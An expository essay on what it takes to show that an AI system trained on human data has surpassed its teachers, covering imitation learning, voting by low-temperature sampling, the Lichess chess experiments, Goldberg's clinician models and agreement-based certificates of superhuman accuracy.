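# Verifying that a system trained on human data has surpassed its teachers

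## What does it mean to surpass the people a system learned from?

Many modern AI systems learn from data that people produced. A chess program can learn from the moves of club players, an image classifier from radiologists' diagnoses of old scans, and a chatbot from text on the internet. The people who produced the data are the system's teachers, and a weaker model used in their place is also called a teacher. Developers sometimes report that such a system outperforms its teachers.

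A system can surpass the people it learned from, even though training pulls it toward what they did and a perfect student should end up about as good as its teachers. But a claim that it has done so must be made specific before anyone can test it. "Better than doctors" might mean better than a randomly chosen doctor, the best doctor, or a committee of doctors, and the evidence might be biopsies or only the opinion of other doctors. Some of these claims are far easier to satisfy than others.

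### What the system copies

Human data comes in four main kinds: demonstrations, labels, text and preferences.

A demonstration is a record of someone acting, such as a chess player's games or a driver's steering. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023), a paper on learning fair decision rules from human examples, describes imitation learning as supervised learning of a policy (a general rule for choosing actions) from recorded sequences of states and actions. In chess, the state is the position and the action is the move. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the move the demonstrator made in each position. The record doesn't show whether that move was good, so if most players at some level fall for the same trap, a model that imitates them faithfully will too.

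Labels are answers to a fixed question, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or whether a film review is positive. Developers often ask several people about each item and keep the majority answer, in which case the model is copying the group's judgment rather than any one person's.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in documents that many people wrote for many purposes. It therefore learns to mimic a group with varied abilities and biases rather than any one person, as Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. It also learns to continue documents rather than answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has been through only this stage of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was",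 it names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Developers usually then train the model on written demonstrations, which are example answers produced for the purpose. That helps on most benchmarks, but Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, suspects that it also shifts the model toward imitating paid raters, who may know less than the specialists whose writing it was first trained on.

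Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text does not cap a model at human ability. Somewhere online there is probably a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could start from the primes and multiply, but a model that sees the product first has to factorise it to predict the primes. Commenters on the essay mostly accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but disputed how much follows, since the objective does not show how far any actual model gets. The same objective also rewards correct prediction of people's mistakes, so a model that knew better would still produce the mistake when continuing a mistaken writer's work.

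Preference data records which of two answers to the same request a person thinks is better. Developers typically fit a reward model to these choices, a function that scores chosen answers higher than rejected ones, and then train the language model to score well. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct and may only be less wrong than the other. In this stage, the system learns from how people judge work, which can differ a good deal from how they produce it. It also becomes less clear who the teachers are. Cunningham cites a summarisation model whose output raters preferred to human-written summaries 70 percent of the time, and adds that the writers may never have been aiming at the raters' criteria. The model outperformed the writers, but the raters were its teachers in the preference stage.

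### Imitation, and what developers add to it

Brown and colleagues (2019) write in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that imitation from demonstrations usually fails to outperform the demonstrator. Most methods either mimic the demonstrator or look for a reward function under which the demonstrator already seems close to optimal. Earlier methods that did better relied on asking a person many further questions, a hand-written reward function, or demonstrations that were already ranked. Their method needs none of these. It creates a ranking by injecting noise and tries to extrapolate from the trend.

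Other additions go much further from the human record. In self-play, a program plays against itself and learns from who won. Cunningham does not count this as imitation, because the rules of the game decide the winner, not human opinion. Search lets a program work through possible continuations before choosing one, so its choice can differ from anything in the data. Offline reinforcement learning starts from recorded decisions, as imitation does. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note in *Transcendence* (2024) that it is explicitly meant to improve on the behaviour policy (the way of choosing that produced the records) and that it assumes a record of how well each decision turned out.

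Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the big recent addition for language models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes it as replacing the learned reward model with a verification function, so the language model earns a reward only for an answer that passes the check. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A small program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

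Suppose a laboratory trains a model on students' homework, then trains it on a million automatically checked problems, and the model ends up beating every student. It has surpassed them, but the homework may have supplied little more than a starting point, and any gain from the checker shouldn't be credited to imitation of the human data. The result gives no reason to expect the same from a model trained on essays, where no such checker exists. Current chatbots commonly mix text prediction, example answers, preferences and verifiable rewards, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced a gain. Even a small added stage can have a large effect. By Lambert's figures, post-training used only about 5 percent of the compute behind DeepSeek R1, the model that made verifiable rewards famous. Crediting imitation would require the model's scores from before the extra signal was added.

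### Better than whom, and at what?

Cunningham separates four grades of "superhuman". Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question and $h_i$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people. Error is the squared distance from $a$, averaged over questions (the $E$ below).

| Grade | The system's error must be no larger than | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$ |
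| Medium | the error of the people's pooled answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | the best person's error | $\min_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | $E[\min_i (a-h_i)^2]$ |

The pooled answer is never worse than the average person, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. It can be better or worse than the best person's answer. One master among twenty beginners will beat the beginners' average and probably the average of all twenty-one, while twenty equally good judges with unrelated errors will do better pooled than any of them does alone. A report that a system beats "humans" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the comparison is with the average person, the best person or the pooled answer. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) specifies the "average" annotator,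 meaning one picked at random from the group, rather than the group's combined label.

The stricter comparison with the best individual now has a formal name. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence. Take $k$ experts $f_1,\dots,f_k$, a model $\hat f$ trained to imitate the mixture of them, and a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving output $y$ to input $x$. A test distribution $p_{\text{test}}$ fixes which inputs come up and how often. The expected reward of any expert or model $f$ is

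$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]$$

and the model transcends its experts when

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f)>\max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i).$$

Accurate imitation alone is not enough to surpass the best expert. In their basic setting, where every expert answers the same range of inputs equally often, a model that reproduced the mixture exactly would earn the plain average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The learned mixture has to be changed before it produces the output, as it was in the chess models they used to demonstrate the effect.

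An invented example shows how much the judgment that a system has surpassed its teachers depends on the choice of comparison. Three botanists label photographs of plants, a system learns from their labels, and DNA tests later identify the correct species. The test photographs are divided equally among trees, grasses and mosses.

| Percent correct | Trees | Grasses | Mosses | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
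| Teacher A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Teacher B | 70 | 95 | 60 | 75 |
| Teacher C | 65 | 70 | 78 | 71 |
| Average teacher | 75 | 75 | 66 | 72 |
| Majority vote of the three | 85 | 85 | 73 | 81 |
| Best teacher for each group | 90 | 95 | 78 | 88 |
| System | 88 | 90 | 56 | 78 |

With a reward of 1 for a correct name and 0 otherwise, the system transcends its teachers, because it scores 78 and the best teacher, Teacher B, scores 75. But it loses to a simple vote among the same three teachers. It is not the best at any one group of plants, and on mosses it does worse than every teacher. If mosses made up 60 percent of the test photographs and the other two groups 20 percent each, the system would drop to 69 and Teacher C would rise to 74. The system would then no longer transcend its teachers, even though neither it nor the botanists had changed.

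The same thing happens with language models on a larger scale. Abreu and colleagues describe a chatbot that converses equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. On a test that mixes the three, the best human is probably a specialist who does badly on the other two, so the chatbot can satisfy the definition without knowing more cryptography than a cryptographer. This kind of superiority is real and useful, but it isn't what most people picture when they hear that a machine has overtaken the experts.

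When performance has several dimensions, averaging them also hides a choice of weights. If a driving system is faster than its demonstrators but brakes harder, whether it has surpassed them depends on how much weight each cost gets. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses a standard that doesn't require choosing weights. An imitator that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every measured cost is acceptable under any cost function that could have defined what the demonstrator would accept. *Superhuman Fairness* notes that beating every demonstration by a margin on every measured cost is often infeasible, so its method minimizes the shortfall. Both standards cover only the costs that were measured.

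All of these comparisons also need a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the test. This baseline can be unfair to those people, as Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* for several language benchmarks.

### Who decides what was right?

The botanists could settle the matter with DNA tests. Evaluations usually rely on something weaker, so it helps to distinguish four terms. Ground truth is the correct answer or the real outcome, whether or not anyone can observe it. A reference standard is whatever the evaluation uses in its place, such as a biopsy, a game result or a panel's majority label. True accuracy is how often a person or system matches ground truth. Agreement is how often two sources give the same answer, right or wrong.

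Suppose two botanists label 100 photographs of white-flowered roadside plants, and both call every plant cow parsley. Eighty are cow parsley, and the other twenty are hemlock, a poisonous lookalike. The botanists agree on every photograph but are right about only 80 percent of them. Measured against their labels, a system that copies them scores 100 percent and a system that identifies every plant correctly scores 80 percent, so anyone who takes the labels for the truth will wrongly conclude that the second system is worse.

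The mistake about the twenty hemlocks is a shared error, one that many teachers make in the same way. Averaging does not remove it, and adding a third botanist who learned from the same field guide would only make the wrong answer look better supported. Such errors are common. Abreu and colleagues remark that non-experts often share misconceptions about a topic. Xu and colleagues point out that two identical labels do not show that either is right, and they criticize many benchmarks for treating agreement with the combined human label as true accuracy.

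The confusion is more serious in some tasks than in others. In some, anyone can check the truth now. A chess game has a winner, and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them, though tests can miss faults. In these tasks, a claim that a system has surpassed its teachers can be tested like any other empirical claim, without giving the teachers' opinion special weight.

Other tasks have a correct answer that is hidden or becomes known only later. A tumour is malignant or benign regardless of what the radiologist wrote, and a molecule is toxic or harmless before anyone tests it. Cunningham includes much of image recognition in this group, since people can believe a photograph shows a dog when it does not. A system could be better than its teachers at such tasks for years and still lose marks on every test based on their labels.

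In other tasks, human judgment itself defines quality. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and contrasts asking which is better with asking who is president of the United States. Cunningham puts the meaning of ordinary sentences in the same category as the poems, because a sentence means roughly what the average person takes it to mean. Content moderation also belongs there for Cunningham, because the right decision is by definition the majority vote of paid raters or the considered view of a senior employee. A system cannot beat the people whose judgment defines the answer, but it can beat individual raters by being more consistent than they are, or beat amateurs when experts set the standard.

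Sometimes the real dispute is about which situation a task belongs to. Xu and colleagues assume that each review has a true sentiment label that nobody can observe, and conclude that some models very probably outperform the average annotator. But if sentiment is just how readers take a review, the true label can only be something like the result of a very large poll of readers. The conclusion is then only that these models very probably predict the poll result better than a randomly chosen reader does.

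## How can a learner end up better than its data?

A model that copies a person's judgments can lose some of that person's mistakes, and so judge better than the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a simple equation to the judgments of each of 29 clinical psychologists. Most of the equations diagnosed patients better than the psychologist they copied, although Goldberg had not used the correct diagnoses to build them. The gain was small, but the equations are simple enough to show where it came from. Recent work on chess programs and language models relies on the same idea and adds two others.

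### Equations that copy clinicians

The psychologists worked from profiles of 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile held 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. Every patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, but the psychologists saw only the scores. They rated each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores. The 11 resulting weights were that psychologist's "model".

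He then measured how well the ratings of people and models correlated with the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average psychologist reached 0.28 and the average model 0.31, and 86 percent of the models beat the psychologist they were modeled on. The result held on new cases, with models built from half the profiles beating their psychologists in 86 percent of the comparisons on the other half. Models built from only a tenth of the profiles still did so in 72 percent of the comparisons on the rest.

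Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, and those swings can only lower accuracy. The regression keeps the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and discards the swings. It also discards anything a weighted sum can't express, such as reading one score differently when another is high. The model therefore wins only if the noise did more harm than the lost subtlety did good. In symbols, the model's correlation minus the person's is

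$$GR_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_s$ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the person's ratings, and $R_e$ measures how closely the best possible weighted sum reproduces the diagnoses. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it captures valid judgment that isn't linear. For the average psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. Compared with the psychologist, the model's correlation with the diagnoses rose by about 0.07 because it was consistent and fell by about 0.05 because it lacked the nonlinear judgment.

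A model can beat the teacher it learned from more easily than it can beat the best teacher. The most accurate psychologist scored 0.39, well above the typical model. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, and a model fitted to that average scored slightly less, 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so the regression had little room to improve accuracy.

The diagnoses came from outside the group of 29, but they were still clinicians' opinions. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, presumably meaning that the diagnosticians had not relied on the test profile. In the largest of those three, with 181 patients, the psychologists scored 0.20 and their models 0.13. The models did better than the psychologists in the other two, which had 77 and 42 patients.

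Where the models did better, the psychologists' expertise may not have been the reason. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared models of judges with weighted sums. Dawes and a colleague drew the weights for these sums at random, fixing in advance only whether a higher score should raise or lower the prediction. The figures below are average correlations with the outcome.

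| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

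Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, or better, on every task except the ellipses, and equal weights beat the judges' weights on every task. Once the researchers had decided whether each score should count for or against, the judges' data seems to have added little. Most of the gain came from adding up the same scores in the same way every time. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found much the same in hiring. Across three datasets with a combined sample of 847, consistent random weights reliably beat the experts. A learner can therefore outperform its teacher without having learned much from it, and a crude control such as random weights is a good way to check whether that has happened.

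Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers averaged 74 percent correct, and the models fitted to their judgments averaged 72 percent. When a reanalysis first rescaled the skewed financial ratios, 72 percent of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

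Later reviews support the general finding but make the gain over experts look small. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found averages of 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the judges across 259 judgment tasks, but warned that only new cases can properly test a model. The models' lead was larger over inexperienced judges and smaller where judges had to work out the cues for themselves. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) excluded studies that gave judges feedback and found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. They report that the models were ahead in 42 tasks, but the effects they list show a lead in 35 and, to two decimal places, a tie in six.

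### Imitation as a vote

A weighted sum of 11 scores has no room for a psychologist's bad days. A large neural network does, and if it imitates perfectly it will make each mistake as often as its teachers did. Sampling from such a copy amounts to picking one of the experts at random for every question. That is why, in the proof by Zhang and colleagues, a perfect copy of $k$ equally represented experts earns only their average reward:

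$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

The way around this limit is to stop choosing answers in proportion to how often the experts gave them. Language models have a setting for this called temperature, written $\tau$. If the model gives answer $y$ probability $p(y)$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ uses

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

(Zhang and colleagues' proof uses a slightly different formula with the same limit.) At $\tau=1$ the probabilities don't change. Three chess moves with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent become about 66, 24 and 11 percent at $\tau=0.5$, and at $\tau=0.1$ the first move gets over 99 percent. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always plays the most probable move. If each expert gives one definite answer, this is in effect a vote, because the model picks the experts' most common answer. Zhang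 and colleagues prove that sampling at every sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert exactly when this vote does.

Because the vote adds up probabilities, it can find an answer that no expert usually gives. Suppose one player finds the right move 40 percent of the time and otherwise blunders with the rook, while a second also finds it 40 percent of the time but otherwise blunders with the queen. Averaging the two gives the right move 40 percent and each blunder 30, so the vote picks the right move. The method even works with a single expert who usually knows the answer but sometimes picks at random, much like Goldberg's inconsistent psychologist.

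Voting can help a great deal if the experts err independently. Suppose 11 experts answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}0.7^{j}\,0.3^{11-j}\approx 0.92.$$

If instead all 11 experts make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as each expert alone. Real experts probably fall in between. Suppose a shared misconception makes them all wrong on 20 percent of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest. Each still scores 70 percent, and the majority scores about 80, but adding more experts with the same misconception cannot raise the majority's score above 80. Voting can also lower accuracy. On questions where each expert independently has only a 40 percent chance of being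 right, the majority of 11 is right about 25 percent of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, though, a learner can surpass experts who are right less than half the time. Abreu and colleagues built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not have learned the answers in earlier training. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom had a random 20 percent of the facts right and a corrupted version of the rest. After training on paragraphs by these experts, GPT-2, a small language model, completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, it stayed near the experts' level.

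Such a large jump is possible because the experts' errors are scattered. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right name for any given fact, while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones. Real misconceptions are rarely scattered this widely.

### The chess models

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real people's mistakes. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess, selected those by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a separate model on each set. The models had 50 million parameters and learned only to predict the text of game records. They were never given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

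At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the ratings in its data.

These ratings come from games against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, not against people. Zhang and colleagues first rated three levels of Stockfish by playing them against three Maia bots, which imitate human players of different strengths and play on Lichess. Several hundred games gave ratings of 1552 ± 45, 1842 ± 45 and 2142 ± 59. Each model then played 100 games against each level. The claim therefore assumes that success against a weakened engine carries over to people. This may not hold exactly, because weakened engines may not make mistakes the way people do.

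The error bars matter more for some models than for others. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 43 percent against the weakest of the three levels, 12 percent against the middle one and 2 percent against the strongest. Most of the information therefore comes from the 100 games against the weakest level, and an error in that level's rating shifts the models' ratings with it. An error of 45 points, or even 90, could not account for the first model's gain of 450 to 500 points, and probably not for the second model's gain of about 200. For the third, the uncertainty is too large to tell a small gain from a small loss.

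The model's moves fit the voting explanation. In 100 games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. This pattern would be expected if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder in different ways. However, most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so each has only one recorded move and no vote is possible. The model has to pool moves from similar positions instead, which the proof does not cover.

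Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its teachers were too alike. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy player rated 1500, while a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. In common positions, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. But those positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and three models are little evidence for an explanation. All three ended up near 1500, so it is also possible that a network this small, playing from text alone, can't get much stronger whoever teaches it. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

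Zhang and colleagues also note that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The model's most probable move is, by construction, one it expects its teachers to make.

### Following the right teacher, and joining what several know

The proof that a model can't surpass its teachers through exact imitation assumes that every expert contributes equally to every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu and colleagues show that such differences alone can lift a model above all its teachers without any change in temperature, an effect they call skill selection.

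Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 percent of legal questions and 20 percent of questions on cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test divided equally between the two subjects, each scores 55 percent. If they write equal amounts about both, an exact imitator also scores 55. But if each writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject, the imitator is right $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.83$ of the time, or 83 percent. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain requires

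$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on question $x$ and $g(a|x)$ is the share of the data on that question that comes from expert $a$. In words, whoever answers a question more often must tend to be the one who answers it better. The condition is necessary but does not guarantee a gain. It can easily fail on topics where enthusiasts write far more than specialists.

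To test this, they divided the facts in their fictional world into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert a different pattern of knowledge. Even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts overall, a model trained on enough experts became almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy was higher when the experts kept more closely to what they knew. The experiment was meant to cover shared misconceptions, which a simple vote can't correct. But the simulated experts' false beliefs seem to have been random and independent of each other, as in the earlier experiment, so part of the gain may again have come from voting.

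Neither of these mechanisms lets a model answer a question that no teacher can answer. To do that, the model has to combine facts from different teachers. One expert might know which town a woman was born in and another the name of that town's mayor, while neither could name the mayor of her birthplace. (Systems that learn from recorded decisions can do something related by joining good parts of different records.) Abreu and colleagues tested whether a larger model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, could combine facts this way. It learned the single facts almost perfectly, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that lay within one expert's knowledge. It correctly answered 34 percent of the two-step questions that required facts from different experts.

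This counts as surpassing the teachers under the formal definition, because no expert could answer any of those questions. But a more useful comparison is the 20 percent achieved by guessing from which names and relations tend to occur together. More varied phrasing raised the score only to 37 percent, while letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns the problem back into skill selection, since some expert knows each step.

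### What each explanation predicts

A claim that a system has surpassed its teachers usually comes with an explanation, and these three explanations lead to different expectations.

| Supposed cause | Where the gain should appear | What should shrink or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing independent errors | Questions where teachers disagree but their commonest answer is right | Sampling at temperature 1, or using teachers who make the same mistakes |
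| Following whoever knows the topic | Tests that span several specialties | Having every teacher contribute equally on every topic |
| Combining knowledge | Questions that no teacher can answer but whose parts different teachers know | Deleting one of the parts from the training data |

If a system improves on its teachers only by removing their errors, it should do about as well as a large poll of them and no better. It may still beat a vote of the three people who labelled a particular photograph, because it also learns from labels on similar photographs. If it improves only by following the right specialist, it should score well on a test that mixes subjects but no better than the best teacher in each subject. Developers can check for both if they record who supplied each label, information that is lost when they keep only the majority label.

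When a system is right where nearly all its teachers make the same mistake, voting can't explain it, because voting would repeat the mistake. Following a specialist can explain it only if some teacher knew better and supplied most of the data on that point. Otherwise, the system must have either inferred the answer from other things the teachers knew or got it from another source, such as pretraining on other data, a reward based on real outcomes, or test answers that leaked into the training set.

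## What can human labels alone prove when there is no answer key?

Human labels alone cannot prove that a system is more accurate than the people who supplied them. A proof also needs an assumption about how the system's mistakes relate to theirs, and training on their labels tends to make the usual assumption false. Statisticians faced the same problem decades ago, when they tried to measure the accuracy of doctors and medical tests without knowing who was ill.

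### How better answers lose marks

Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority answer is then right 97.2 percent of the time. If a benchmark uses that majority as its answer key, a system that is always right scores 97.2 percent, because it is marked wrong wherever the majority is wrong. A system that copies the majority scores 100 percent.

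In general, if the labels are right a share $q$ of the time and a system's mistakes are independent of theirs, a system with true accuracy $a$ will score

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

on yes-or-no questions. A perfect system scores $q$. The only way to score higher than $q$ is to repeat some of the labels' mistakes.

This limit on human labels does little harm while systems are far worse than people. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 testing chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. The grades would have ranked the programs well for decades, then stopped working in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win.

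Researchers also sometimes mistake the rate at which annotators agree with one another for the highest score a model could achieve. Xu and colleagues object that this limit has not been proved, and the three annotators are a counterexample. Any two of them agree on 82 percent of the questions ($0.9^2+0.1^2$), while the perfect system matches their majority on 97.2 percent.

### Two bounds from agreement

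Xu and colleagues try to make up for the missing answer key by comparing the lowest true accuracy the system could have with the highest the average annotator could have. If the system's figure is higher, the system must be better. Both figures come from agreement rates, which anyone can count.

The optimistic figure for people starts from the fact that two annotators agree whenever both are right, and sometimes also when both make the same mistake. Their agreement rate is therefore at least the rate at which both are right. The first assumption is that when one annotator is right, another is no less likely to be right than usual. That seems reasonable, since an easy question is easy for everyone. Write $\ell_i$ for annotator $i$'s label and $\ell_\star$ for the true one. Then

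$$P(\ell_i=\ell_j)\;\ge\;P(\ell_i=\ell_\star,\ \ell_j=\ell_\star)\;\ge\;P(\ell_i=\ell_\star)\,P(\ell_j=\ell_\star).$$

Averaged over all pairs of $K$ annotators, the right-hand side becomes the square of their average accuracy. So

$$\text{average human accuracy}\;\le\;U=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}.$$

The sum also pairs each annotator with themselves, which raises the bound because people always agree with themselves. Xu and colleagues also use a relaxed version that leaves out these self-pairs, but they prove only that it converges to the strict one as the number of annotators grows. The relaxed version holds if the annotators are equally accurate but can fail otherwise. For example, someone who is always right and someone who guesses will agree on half of all yes-or-no questions, which gives a relaxed bound of 70.7 percent, below their average accuracy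 of 75 percent.

For the system, the comparison is with the pooled label $\ell_G$, usually the majority answer. The system's label $\ell_M$ can match it in two ways: both are right, or both make the same mistake. The second assumption is that where the pooled label is wrong, the system gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. (Xu and colleagues put it slightly more broadly, as at least as often as any single wrong answer.) Swapping the repeated mistakes for those right answers can then only raise the total:

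$$\begin{aligned}P(\ell_M=\ell_G)&=P(\text{both right})+P(\text{same mistake})\\&\le P(\text{both right})+P(\text{only the system right})=P(\ell_M=\ell_\star).\end{aligned}$$

Under this assumption, ordinary benchmark accuracy is a lower bound on true accuracy. A system receives a certificate when its agreement with the pooled label exceeds $U$. Xu and colleagues call the second assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it.

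### A correct certificate and a false one

The method gives the right answer for the three independent annotators. Their pairwise agreement of 82 percent limits their average accuracy to 90.6 percent by the relaxed bound and 93.8 percent by the strict one. A system that is right 97 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, passes both tests because it matches their majority on $0.97\times0.972+0.03\times0.028$, or 94.4 percent, of the questions.

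The system only just passes with the strict bound. Its real advantage of seven points shrinks to a margin of 0.6, and a system that was right 96 percent of the time would fail. Small margins also take a lot of data to confirm. The paper's formula for sampling error implies that 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 questions with the relaxed bound and about 140,000 with the strict one. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system is no better than people.

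Now suppose the annotators share mistakes. All three are right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On each of the other 200, two are wrong, and the three take turns being the one who is right. A system learns to copy the majority answer perfectly.

| Percent | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| Relaxed bound on the average annotator | 90.6 | 93.1 |
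| Strict bound on the average annotator | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| System's agreement with the majority | 94.4 | 100 |
| Average annotator's true accuracy | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| System's true accuracy | 97.0 | 80.0 |

The system easily passes the test for surpassing the annotators, even though it is worse than they are. The bound on the annotators is still correct because the first assumption holds. An annotator is right on 86.7 percent of all questions and on 92.3 percent of those that another annotator gets right. The second assumption fails because the system repeats all 200 of the majority's mistakes.

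A system that answered all 1,000 questions correctly would match the majority on only 800 and get no certificate. No system could pass the strict test here and also be more accurate than the average annotator. Passing requires at least 955 matches, so the system must repeat at least 155 of the majority's mistakes. That leaves at most 845 correct answers, compared with about 867 for the average annotator.

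More data does not help either. Xu and colleagues attach a confidence score to each certificate. For the copying system, that score is about 0.69 with 1,000 questions and would be above 0.9999 with 10,000 questions in the same proportions. The score accounts only for sampling error, so a larger test makes the false conclusion look more certain.

Training on the annotators' labels makes this kind of failure likely, because it rewards the system for repeating the mistakes that most of them share. Random guessing satisfies the assumption because a guesser has learned nothing from the labels. If the majority's mistakes are isolated accidents, a trained system can avoid many of them by drawing on similar items, and the assumption may well hold. Goldberg's equations avoided the errors psychologists made on bad days in this way. Whether the assumption holds for a trained system therefore depends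 on which kind of mistake is more common, and agreement rates don't show that.

### The published certificates

Xu and colleagues applied their method to two well-known language tests. SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative by three people. SNLI has 10,000 test pairs of sentences, each with five labels for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

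| System | Test | Agreement with pooled label (%) | Relaxed bound (%) | Strict bound (%) | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SST-2 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 96.0 | below 0 |
| StructBERT | SST-2 | 97.1 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI's first GPT | SNLI | 89.9 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 0.93 |
| SemBERT | SNLI | 91.9 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 0.9999 |

A score below zero provides no guarantee. On a version of the film test with five grades of sentiment, the best system reached 59.1 percent, below even the relaxed bound of 66.0 percent.

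The confidence scores all use the relaxed bound. With the strict bound in the same formula, StructBERT's score falls below zero, SemBERT's falls to about 0.7, and the GPT model no longer passes. The strict bound may be too harsh, though, because the labels came from a large pool of annotators. If items were assigned to them at random, the first, second and third labels would be about equally accurate, and the relaxed bound would be safe.

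The second assumption is a bigger worry. All four systems trained on labels from the same projects that produced the test labels, so any misreading common among those annotators was in the training data too. A score of 0.9999 provides almost no evidence about that risk.

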